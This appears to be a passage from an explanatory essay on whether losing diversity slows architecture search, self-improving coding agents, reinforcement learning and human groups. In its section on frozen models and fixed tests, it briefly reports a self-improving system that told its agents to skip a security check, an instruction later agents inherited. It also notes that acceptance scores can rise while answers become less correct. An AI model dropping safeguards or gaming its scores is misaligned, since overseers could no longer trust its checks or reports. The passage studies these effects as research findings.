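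Developers therefore combine the two. In the same report, hybrids consistently beat standard attention across a range of training budgets, although the developers were testing their own design. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) found that models mixing transformer and Mamba layers beat models with only one type, at sizes up to 3 billion weights and on texts up to 32,000 tokens. *Speed Always Wins* (2025) lists much larger hybrids, such as Jamba, with 52 billion weights, and MiniMax-01, with 456 billion.

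The linear layer that works best on its own does not always work best when combined with standard attention. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025), GatedDeltaNet was the most accurate linear design at 340 million weights, but HGRN2 came out ahead once some standard attention layers were added. A developer who picked the best linear layer before adding standard attention would have missed the better combination.

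Whether a hybrid is still a transformer depends partly on the definition. A narrow definition requires standard attention in every block, which excludes Solar Open 2. A broad one requires only a stack of blocks that alternately mix information between tokens and process each token separately, and most hybrids meet it. Language models have largely converged on one architecture by the broad definition, but have begun to branch by the narrow one. The branches can also rejoin, which is rare among distant species. For example, researchers proposed state-space models as a replacement for attention, but these models have done especially well in combination with it.

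Diffusion language models learn and write differently from ordinary ones, but they don't require a new architecture. They start from masked or scrambled text and fill it in over several passes, so they can write many tokens at once. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that diffusion models need 16 to 23 times as much training compute as ordinary language models for the same quality of prediction. The 16-fold estimate came from comparing diffusion and ordinary models built from similar transformers. The paper's own estimate is substantially lower than 16. It also cites studies in which one kind of diffusion model eventually overtook ordinary ones when training data was scarce and models saw the same text many times. The better choice therefore depends on whether data or compute runs out first.

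### Scaling curves that cross

A better architecture might exist but never be tested at full size. Developers can't afford to train every candidate at that size, so they test small versions and scale up the best ones. This is reliable only if the candidates rank the same at every size.

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and it often falls with training compute C along a curve L = aC^(−b). Suppose design A has a = 4 and b = 0.05, while design B has a = 5 and b = 0.07:

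| Training compute | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 3.62 |
| 10,000 | 2.52 | 2.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.59 | 1.38 |

The curves cross where C^0.02 = 5/4, at a compute of about 70,000, and B's advantage keeps growing beyond that point. To match B's loss at a compute of 1 million, A would need 2.9 times as much compute, and at 100 million it would need 18 times as much. But a developer who compared them at a compute of 100 would discard B, and repeating the test at that size would not reveal the mistake.

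The developer could instead test each design at two small sizes and compare the slopes. Between sizes 1 and 100, A's loss falls by 21% and B's by 28%, which suggests that B will catch up. But a small measurement error would greatly change the predicted crossing. If the estimated difference in b were 0.015 instead of 0.02, the crossing would move from 70,000 to about 2.9 million. If it were 0.025, the crossing would move to about 7,500.

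Architecture rankings do change with size in practice. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one could differ from one scale to another. The transformer itself would have failed some small tests. In *On the Bias Against Inductive Biases* (2021), small transformers that learned from images did much worse than convolutional networks, which have a built-in preference for combining nearby pixels, although very large transformers of this type led the field.

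Current development still faces this problem. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), about a model family from Alibaba, describes cases where measurements during pre-training agreed but later evaluations diverged. It identifies slow evaluation as the main bottleneck and calls for a medium-sized test that takes less compute and reliably predicts how designs rank after post-training.

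### Gains from architectural change

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much more efficient the transformer is than the LSTM, an older architecture that reads tokens one at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer was more efficient throughout this range, but a developer who looked only at the easier target would have greatly underestimated its advantage at larger scales.

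They also changed four features of the modern transformer, including its normalisation and its method of encoding word order, back to older versions. This made the model somewhat less efficient but hardly altered the slope of its curve. Extrapolating to the amount of training compute typical of notable models in 2023, they estimated these gains over the LSTM:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total |
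|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Later refinements, including mixture of experts | 2.6 times | 12% |

The shares compare the logarithms of the gains because the gains multiply. On these figures, one change of architecture achieved far more than all the measured refinements since. That is a reason to keep looking outside the transformer family, although one large past gain doesn't show that another is available. The figures depend on extrapolating from transformers with at most 29 million weights, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in training data.

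### The hardware lottery

A research idea, such as an architecture, can also succeed because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, and not because it is better than its rivals. Hooker (2020) calls this the "hardware lottery" in *The Hardware Lottery*.

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, are fast when they can do many multiplications at once. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text together, while an LSTM has to process them one at a time, which leaves much of the chip idle. Suppose one design needs 100 units of computation and runs at half the chip's top speed, while another needs 50 units but runs at a tenth of the top speed. The first takes 200 units of time and the second takes 500. On a chip that ran both at half speed, the second would take 100 units of time and be the faster design.

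Designers adapt their architectures to the chips they have. According to *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (2025), the second version of Mamba gave up a little expressiveness to train much faster on modern hardware. The Mellum 2 developers chose every component with efficiency on ordinary GPUs as a constraint. Chip makers in turn design for the most popular models, so popular architectures gain increasing returns, as in Arthur's lock-in model.

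*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers could lead developers to neglect text diffusion even if it were better in the long run. This is a weak example, because many diffusion models are transformers and can benefit from the same chips. Designs that work through a text one step at a time are at greater risk of neglect. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also influence hardware, for instance by writing algorithms for a new kind of chip before it is widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build it.

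The transformer's fit with GPUs can't fully explain its lead over the LSTM, because Gundlach and colleagues counted operations instead of hours and found that the transformer still needed far fewer. It is harder to establish whether the transformer would keep its lead if researchers tuned both designs with equal effort, since they have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap.

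Developers have replaced standard attention in many layers when an alternative saved enough work, which is some evidence against strong lock-in. But changing an architecture can mean giving up most of what an older model has learned. Solar Open 2 took only about 2.3% of its weights from its predecessor because the rest did not carry over to the new design. A company with an expensive trained model therefore has a reason to prefer changes that preserve more of it.

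The best evidence that architectures converge on one design would be developers inventing attention without having heard of it. Human researchers already know about attention, so they can't provide this evidence, but an automated search might.

### What automated searches find

An automated architecture search tests many designs from a set of allowed designs, called its search space, and uses the results to choose what to test next. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) reports that common search spaces range from a few thousand designs to more than 10²⁰.

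Early architecture searches did little better than chance. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found that picking designs at random and stopping the poor ones early did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) compared eight search methods on five image datasets. Most performed about the same and rarely found a design much better than the average one in their search space. In one popular search space, the details left to the search affected performance less than the overall structure, which people had chosen beforehand.

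Even a large search space can contain only similar designs. *DASH* (2026) reduces the design of a hybrid to choosing a type of attention for each layer. With two types and 40 layers, for example, there are 2⁴⁰ designs, or about a trillion, all with the same overall structure. *Composer* (Acun, 2026) describes a search that tests small hybrids and enlarges the best. The enlarged hybrids beat Llama 3.2, an open-weight transformer from 2024, at sizes from 350 million to 8 billion weights.

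In more recent searches, language models propose the designs. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Meta's Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to have AI agents design models beyond the standard transformer, as a step towards recursive self-improvement. The abstract reports 14 architectures, which consistently beat Llama 3.2 at a billion weights. All were either transformers or transformer-Mamba hybrids. But people had defined the design space and supplied its basic components, as Scripps AI Enablement's *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)* points out.

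*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that had more freedom to write new code, but only within linear attention. It ran 1,773 experiments on small models. At 1.3 billion parameters, the best design scored 0.97 points above the baseline on average, compared with 0.34 for Mamba-2. The strongest designs tended to share the same components, convolutions and gates (which control how much information passes through).

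That similarity is poor evidence that the designs converged independently. Each new design started from one of the ten best so far, and the system drew on a collection of about 100 human papers. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify where the ideas in the 105 best designs came from. It attributed 48.6% to the human literature, 44.8% to the system's own earlier experiments and only 6.6% to invention. The system also stopped any design that trained at less than half the baseline's speed, so ideas suited to a different kind of chip were unlikely to survive.

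A search can also stall because of its rule for accepting changes. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), a single AI agent ran about 100 experiments on an unusual image model. The agent kept a change only if it improved on the best result so far, like the search that stops at design 3 in the row of nine. One early idea produced about 80% of the total gain on a standard image test, and a long run of experiments then achieved little. Progress resumed after the researchers gave the agent access to published papers, though they changed other things at the same time. They later suggested five example directions, and the agent tried versions of all five.

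In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (October 2026), Liu, An and colleagues tried to avoid such stalls by giving each of 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra a profile of a different field, such as dynamical systems or Bayesian filtering. The team's best design scored 1.04 on a combined measure of improvement. Without the profiles, the best score was 0.54, which the search reached in round 22 of 80 and never beat. This supports the exploration claim and suggests that varied instructions can help even when every agent is the same model. But Liu and colleagues ran each version only once, so luck may account for part of the difference.

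The winning design's results also show that rankings can change with model size. On common-sense questions, it scored 0.3 points below the baseline at 150 million weights but 1.9 points above it at 1.3 billion. Its lead in retrieving facts from long texts shrank from 4.0 points to 0.4.

Liu and colleagues could not have found a design outside the transformer's overall structure, because they allowed changes only to the part that carries information between tokens. They fixed the depth, the width and the feed-forward layers, and rejected any design that took at least 1.2 times as long per training step as the baseline. Like the other searches, theirs can show that one design beats another within a family, but not that the family is the best one.

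To find out whether separate searches would arrive at attention, researchers would have to start them from simple mathematical operations, without attention layers or papers about transformers. They would also have to test promising designs at several sizes and keep some that run slowly on current chips. Most candidates in such a search would probably learn almost nothing, which is one reason researchers narrow the search space.

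## Does losing diversity slow self-improving AI?

It is easier to test whether losing diversity slows self-improvement than whether self-improvement converges on one best design. Researchers can run a self-improving system with and without a source of variety and compare the scores. The most direct tests so far use coding agents, which are programs that direct a language model to write and run code. Because an agent is a program, it can rewrite its own code.

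### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. Their system starts from one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. It then repeats these steps 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
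2. The parent goes through the logs of its own test results, proposes a feature that might help, and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The system tests this child on 10 programming tasks, and on a larger set if it passes.
4. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The tests came from two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks agents to fix problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot mostly asks for new solutions in several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system:

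| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always continues from the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always branches from the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Archive, but the first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |

On all 225 Polyglot tasks, the full system's best agent scored 30.7%, up from 14.2%.

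Without the archive, the system barely improved. This is weaker evidence for the exploration claim than it appears, because removing the archive had two effects. It left only one agent to branch from, and it made mistakes permanent. If a rewrite damaged the editing tool without completely breaking it, every later agent had to work with the damaged tool. In the SWE-bench run without an archive, only 32.5% of new agents could edit code at all, compared with 51.3% in the full system.

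In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues report a version that always branches from the best agent, which helps separate the two effects. A bad rewrite wastes one attempt, because the next attempt starts from the best agent again, but this version never builds on a weaker agent. It recovered 16.7 of the 27 points lost without an archive on SWE-bench, and 16 of the 24 lost on Polyglot. Most of the archive's benefit therefore came from being able to go back to a good agent. At most 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot came from branching more widely.

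There is some direct evidence that weaker agents led to stronger ones. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at steps 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that branched only from the best agent so far would have abandoned that lineage.

The size of the benefit is less certain. The 8-point difference amounts to four tasks out of 50. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues report no standard deviation for the version that branches from the best agent.

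A later comparison found a smaller gap. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) used newer language models to compare the Darwin Gödel Machine with SICA, a system that also branches from its best agent. Both started at 40% on 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% and SICA 50.0%, a difference of two tasks, even though SICA ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget. On Polyglot, the scores were 27.1% and 25.4%, respectively.

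### The same test in Hyperagents

*Hyperagents* extends the Darwin Gödel Machine beyond coding and also lets agents rewrite the procedure that produces new agents. It repeats the test without an archive on two tasks, with five runs of each version. In one task, agents predict whether a conference accepted a paper. In the other, they write the reward that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

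| Task | First agent | With archive | Without archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) |
| Robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

The differences are statistically significant, but the zeros exaggerate the effect on paper review. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so a run that never fixed the format stayed at zero however well the underlying model could judge papers. As before, the version without an archive is flawed because each new agent automatically replaces its predecessor. The main baselines don't include a version that always returns to the best agent, so they can't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of being able to undo a mistake.

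The robot task also shows that an archive does not guarantee escape from a local optimum. The final test scored how high the robot raised its body. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that researchers had adapted by hand often produced a robot that just stood tall, while the new system almost always produced one that jumped, which scored higher. Both systems had archives, so the difference probably came from the new system's ability to change its own improvement procedure.

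### Scores and descendants

Branching from the best agent makes sense if good agents have good descendants. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing the scores that guide SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine with the best score among each agent's descendants. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44, so an agent's own score accounted for only 7% to 19% of the variation in its best descendant's score.

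Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, scores an agent by the combined test results of the agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 of its 10 tests and its descendants pass 20 of 50, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 35 of 50. A does better on its own tests, but its line has passed 26 of 60 tests (43%) and B's has passed 39 of 60 (65%), so the system is more likely to branch from B. This lineage score is a practical counterpart to Harris's lineage exponent.

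To test the new estimate fairly, Wang and colleagues left out the branch that contained the best descendant. The correlation was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot when they gave more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench correlation was 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agents scored 56.7% on SWE-bench and 30.5% on Polyglot. It used less than half the computing time of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

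These results are a reason to keep agents with mediocre scores, since a search that discards them will lose some of the best lineages. They don't show that more variety is always better. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gradually concentrates on the most promising lineages as its budget runs out, and it did better than a system that spread its effort by score and number of children.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) also improved results by choosing parents more carefully. A language model compares pairs of agents before the slow tests finish, and the system uses these judgements to decide which agents to branch from. It reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark in 30 steps, compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7% in 80, and three repeat runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. But it used a different model to rewrite the agents, so the search method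 may not explain the whole gain.

### Combining branches

In an archive, separate branches can make different discoveries, but an agent normally inherits only from its own ancestors. Several later systems let branches learn from one another. *Mendel Gödel Machine* describes a system that shows an agent how one from another branch handled the same task. If the other agent succeeded, the first tries to work out what made the difference and adapts its own code.

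This system improved from 50.8% to 93.2% on 60 Polyglot tasks. Without comparisons between branches, it reached 74.6% with the same number of evaluations. This experiment comes closer to testing diversity than removing an archive does, because both versions could return to earlier agents but only the full system could use the differences between branches.

In the same paper's tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which compares neither branches nor an agent's results on different tasks, scored 77.9% under the same conditions. That is 3.3 points more than the new system scored without comparisons between branches. This version of the new system still compared an agent's results on different tasks, so either those comparisons do harm on their own or differences of a few points are partly luck. The developers acknowledge that they could afford few independent runs. They also did not test whether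 comparing agents from different branches helps more than comparing close relatives, so some of the gain from comparing branches may come from seeing any second attempt at a task.

*MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives all branches a shared record of which changes helped and which hurt. Before each rewrite, the system retrieves up to five successes and five failures that came from other parents. It limits repetition among the successes and sometimes tells agents to try a neglected kind of change, such as a new tool when most recent changes have been to instructions. Over five runs, the median score on paper review was 0.79, compared with 0.71 in *Hyperagents*, and the system found its best agent after 36 steps instead of 100. But Bhutani and colleagues took the 0.71 from the published paper instead of rerunning that system. The gain also may not come from diversity, because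 the method changes several things at once and remembering failures would help even a search with a single branch.

### Frozen models and fixed tests

In all these experiments, the language model's weights stayed fixed. The agents rewrote the tools, instructions and procedures around the model, so their variety was limited to what one or two fixed models could propose. The benefit of a rewrite can also depend on the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%, but its best Polyglot agent raised that model's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

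The tests were also fixed. Once agents solve 93% of a set of tasks, there is little room left to measure whether more variety would help. A score may also stop measuring what people want. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the scores a system uses to accept changes can rise while its answers become less correct by an outside measure.

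They also describe an experiment on *Hyperagents* in which contaminated tasks led the system to instruct its agents to skip a security check. Later agents inherited the instruction and kept it even after further evolution on clean tasks. Inheritance can therefore preserve both useful stepping stones and faults that the tests miss.

### Entropy in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a checker marks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This usually makes the model's attempts more alike. Researchers measure the effect by entropy, H, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favours one. The quantity exp(H) can be read as a number of equally likely options, so it is 2 if two tokens are equally likely and 1 if one token is certain.

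In 2025 Ganqu Cui and colleagues trained eleven open models on mathematics and programming without doing anything to keep entropy high. They found that the score R closely followed the formula

R = −a·exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, for example, the scores are:

| Equally likely options, exp(H) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1 |
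|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, R | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Entropy can't fall below zero, so exp(H) can't fall below 1 and the score can't rise above b − a, which is 0.60 here. At that point the model makes the same attempt at a problem every time, so no attempt earns more reward than another. Improvement stops for the same reason as in Fisher's theorem, where the gain is zero once the variance is zero. Most models approached their ceiling early, with about three-quarters of both the gain in score and the loss of entropy coming in the first 200 training steps, a twelfth of the total.

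The formula alone does not prove that lost entropy causes the ceiling, because entropy also falls when a model becomes rightly confident. But a ceiling of 0.60 would mean that the model had become certain of wrong answers to the other 40% of problems. Cui and colleagues also tried to slow the loss directly, by restricting training on the small share of tokens that reduced entropy most. Average scores rose by about 2 points for a model with 7 billion weights and about 6 points for one with 32 billion. These gains are better evidence that lost entropy helps cause the ceiling, and they show that a different training method can raise it.

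### One attempt and many

A model that has lost variety may still look better on an ordinary test, which usually allows one attempt at each problem. Suppose a model uses method A on 90% of its attempts and method B on the other 10%, without being able to tell which method suits a problem. A solves half of the problems and B solves a different 40%. Since A succeeds more often, training pushes the model towards using A every time:

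| | One attempt | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training: mostly A, sometimes B | 49% | 85% |
| After training: always A | 50% | 50% |

Training raises the single-attempt score by one point but lowers the 20-attempt score by 35 points. The trained model can no longer solve any problem that needs method B, so it will earn no rewards on those problems in later rounds, and further training of the same kind cannot easily bring B back. If the model could instead learn which method each problem needs, it could solve 90% of the problems on the first attempt without losing anything.

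Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models in 2025. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models (the versions before that training) when each had one attempt, but the base models often solved more when each had dozens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made existing solutions more likely and did not teach new ones. Training on a stronger model's output did let models solve new problems.

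Critics replied that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning behind it was also correct. On recent AIME problems, the trained model then stayed ahead at every number of attempts. Their result depends on another language model's judgments of the reasoning.

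Nvidia researchers led by Mingjie Liu replied that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems, with measures to prevent an early loss of entropy. The trained model solved some types of problem that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. But on some mathematics tests where the base model was already strong, the score still fell when the model was allowed many attempts.

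Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to solve new problems, but it often also makes the model's solutions less diverse, by an amount that depends on the method. When a model is improved in rounds, its score over many attempts may be a better guide than its score on a single attempt, because each round can only reward solutions that the model still sometimes finds.

### Training on model output

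A model can also lose variety by learning from text that earlier models wrote. Zenil and colleagues use "model collapse" for the loss or distortion that can build up when each generation of models trains on the output of the last. Rare content is the most vulnerable. Suppose one document in 1,000 is in a particular dialect, and each model trains on 1,000 documents from its predecessor. There is a 37% chance that the next model sees no documents in that dialect, in which case it cannot pass the dialect on.

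Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed the effect in 2024 by training a series of small language models, each on text generated by the previous one. The models got worse at predicting real text over several generations. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in each round.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, argued that collapse depends on throwing old data away. In their simple statistical model, if each generation's output replaces all earlier data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is 100 times as large after 100 generations as after one. If the output is added to the earlier data, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.6) times its first value. They found the same contrast in experiments with language models and image models.

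Adding data works even though the original documents become a shrinking share of the total. Zenil and colleagues make a similar point about fresh outside data. If a generation gives outside data a weight of α, a fraction 1 − α of the model's existing error remains. With weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the remaining error after t generations is 1/(t + 1), which shrinks towards zero. With weights of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of the error is permanent. Outside data can therefore become rarer and still remove the error, as long as it does not become rare too quickly. The calculation leaves out the random losses that come from training on a limited sample.

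Stored data resembles an archive of agents because both preserve something the latest version has lost. But model collapse gives only limited support to the exploration claim, because it concerns models that learn to imitate their predecessors. As Zenil and colleagues point out, even perfect imitation would produce no improvement. Improvement also requires a way to tell better outputs from worse ones, such as a proof checker or an experiment. Keeping the original data prevents one kind of decline but doesn't provide such a check.

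### The shadow evaluations

AI research itself has no fixed list of tasks. The closest evidence comes from the 2026 shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, an experiment with two unpublished papers, which Salvaggio cites. The agents settled on a research direction within ten hours and kept to it even when the results were poor. The papers' human authors rejected both of the resulting studies.

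We would expect this from a search that has stopped exploring, but lack of diversity is only one possible cause. The agents may not have detected that their results were poor, or they may have detected it and continued because their instructions rewarded a finished paper. Two papers are also too few to show how often this happens.

Letting a single agent start again could also be a remedy, as well as using more varied agents. Suppose that any one direction has a 30% chance of working. An agent that never changes direction succeeds 30% of the time, while three agents that choose independently have a 66% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.7³). A single agent that recognises failure and makes two fresh choices also has a 66% chance, though it may take three times as long. A test of diversity would give the same total working time to one agent that can start again, to several copies with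 the same instructions, and to several agents with different models or instructions. If the varied group did best, its advantage could not come merely from having more attempts.

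## Does losing diversity slow groups of people?

Researchers have made such comparisons with people for decades, keeping a group's size and working time fixed while varying how much its members differ or how quickly they copy one another. Much of the evidence comes from simulations, which show only what would happen if people behaved as modeled. Experiments with real groups are fewer, and their results conflict.

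### Learning from an organisation's code

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, modelled an organisation that learns from its members while they learn from it. He called the organisation's shared beliefs its code. In a real firm, the code would include procedures, rules and customs. The model's world consists of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. The 50 members start with random beliefs about each fact, including having no opinion, and the code starts with no opinions at all. Two things then happen in each period:

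- Where a member disagrees with the code, the member adopts the code's belief with probability p₁.
- The code moves towards the majority view of the members whose beliefs are more accurate overall than the code, at a rate that depends on p₂.

Eventually the code and all the members hold the same beliefs, some of them false, and learning stops. In March's simulations, final knowledge was highest when the code learned quickly and the members learned slowly. Fast learning helps members at first, because the code is usually more accurate than the average member. But the code can improve only through members who disagree with it. Suppose the code is wrong about a fact and ten members are right. If p₁ is 0.1, about eight of them will still be right two periods later, but if p₁ is 0.9, probably none will be.

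A group with both fast learners (p₁ = 0.9) and slow learners (p₁ = 0.1) ended with more knowledge than a uniform group with the same average learning rate. The slow learners contributed most of the improvements, but the fast learners knew more until the group reached its final state. Members therefore have little reason to learn slowly, even though the organisation needs some who do.

New recruits can also restore lost diversity. When members learned quickly, moderate turnover improved the code, even though the average recruit knew less than the person who had left. Turnover mattered most when the world changed. If each fact has a 2% chance of flipping in each period, a belief that starts correct and never changes has an 83% chance of being correct after 10 periods, but only 56% after 50. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose and then fell to chance level. With 10% turnover per period,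 it stayed at a moderate level.

Nobody in March's model observes the facts directly, but the model assumes that the organisation can identify the members who know more than the code. Without that ability, the organisation could not tell a useful dissenter from a mistaken one.

### Scientists choosing between two treatments

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman gives an example in which sharing evidence leads a group to the wrong answer. Four medical researchers are comparing a new treatment with an old one whose success rate they already know. At the start, they put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each tests the treatment that seems better to them, so only the last two test the new one.

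Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both tests give results that would be more likely if it were worse (a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.4). If all four researchers see both results, Bayes' rule lowers their probabilities that the new treatment is better to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. They all go back to the old treatment, so they get no more evidence about the new one and never discover their mistake. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56 and she would have tested the new treatment again.

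In Zollman's simulations, groups in which each scientist saw only two neighbours' results were slower than groups in which everyone saw all the results, but they found the better treatment more often. As with Hayek's local knowledge, this benefit did not require different kinds of mind, since the scientists all reasoned in the same way and differed only in their starting beliefs and the evidence they saw.

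The benefit also depends on the differences eventually disappearing. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that either limited communication or extreme starting beliefs could keep both options under study long enough, but when the two conditions were combined, the scientists never agreed on the truth. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that measures to preserve diversity can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

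Zollman's simulations used a particularly hard problem, in which the treatments succeeded 50% and 50.1% of the time. The better treatment would fail more often than it succeeded in about 46% of trials with 1,000 patients each. If its success rate were 52.5%, this would happen in only about 5% of such trials.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with a wider range of values. For ten scientists who each treated 1,000 patients per round, the advantage of limited communication was below 2% when the better treatment's success rate was 51%, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained less from limited communication. With 100 scientists and the original success rates, full communication led to the right answer in 99.12% of runs, after an average of 20 rounds. Limited communication raised this to 100% but took 1,977 rounds.

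Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limited communication helps only when the treatments are very similar, the group is small and each round yields little data. They suggest that even then, scientists could share everything and guard against early agreement by preserving variety in what they test, for example by requiring more data before rejecting a treatment or having some scientists keep testing the less promising one.

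### Sparse and dense networks

In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups searching a landscape with many peaks. Each agent copied a better-performing neighbour if it had one, and otherwise tried a small change of its own. Groups whose networks spread information quickly did better at first but worse in the long run, because their agents soon gathered on the same peak.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found the opposite in a 2012 experiment with groups of 16 people. The players searched a map for the point with the highest payoff and could see what their neighbours had found. Groups in networks that spread information quickly did better, even though the map had several peaks.

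Derex and Boyd (2016) point out in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* that Mason and Watts's players could try any point on the map at any time. A group on a lower peak could leave it in one jump, whereas Lazer and Friedman's agents could explore only by small changes. The simulated agents also always copied a neighbour who did better, while people can choose to keep exploring.

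Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, offer another explanation, that a network's effect depends on what its members share. They gave each of 16 simulated agents one of 100 skills, which let it see some distant solutions that others could not. An agent that copied moved to its best neighbour's solution. An agent that collaborated kept its own position and used its neighbours' skills to see more ways forward. A line of agents, each connected only to those next to it, did better than a fully connected group when agents only copied, but worse when they only collaborated.

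This explains how communication can reduce or add to a group's options, but it applies only loosely to Mason and Watts's experiment, because their players had no special skills to share.

Copying can also worsen a group's best solution while improving its average, as it did when Akçakır and colleagues compared simulated agents who copied with agents who worked alone on a landscape with many peaks. The average matters more to a fishing fleet, which needs most of its boats to find fish, than to a research team that needs only one member to find the answer. The simulated groups could get much of the benefit on both measures by collaborating first and copying later.

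Evidence from people working on realistic problems is also mixed. In 16 data science competitions, groups with less efficient networks consistently found better statistical models (Brackbill and Centola, 2020, *Impact of network structure on collective learning*). However, *Patterns of ties in problem-solving networks and their dynamic properties* cites a review of 37 studies in which teams with more connections did modestly better, along with other studies in which a moderate number of connections was best or the number made no difference. Studies of existing teams are harder to interpret because success may encourage people to talk to each other more.

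### An experiment with partly connected groups

Derex and Boyd designed a task in which a group had to combine separate discoveries to reach the best solutions. They put 144 students into groups of six and asked them to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. On each of 72 turns, a player mixed three ingredients and received a score. Certain mixtures unlocked a new ingredient on one of two paths, A or B, and each new ingredient made better mixtures possible. After the third ingredient on a path, players could go further only by combining it with the third ingredient on the other path.

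In 12 of the groups, all six players saw one another's results throughout. Each of the other 12 groups was split into three pairs that worked separately for 36 turns. Players then took turns visiting other pairs.

| Groups that discovered | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| Third ingredient on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Third ingredient on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

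All seven groups that discovered both ingredients were partly connected. If the connections had made no difference, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 440. All seven then combined the ingredients to make a further discovery.

Players usually copied a useful new ingredient within two turns. In fully connected groups, this produced higher scores at first but soon put everyone on the same path. Trying the other path would have lowered their scores for a while, so the players didn't try it. On average, these groups found their best mixture after only 35 turns.

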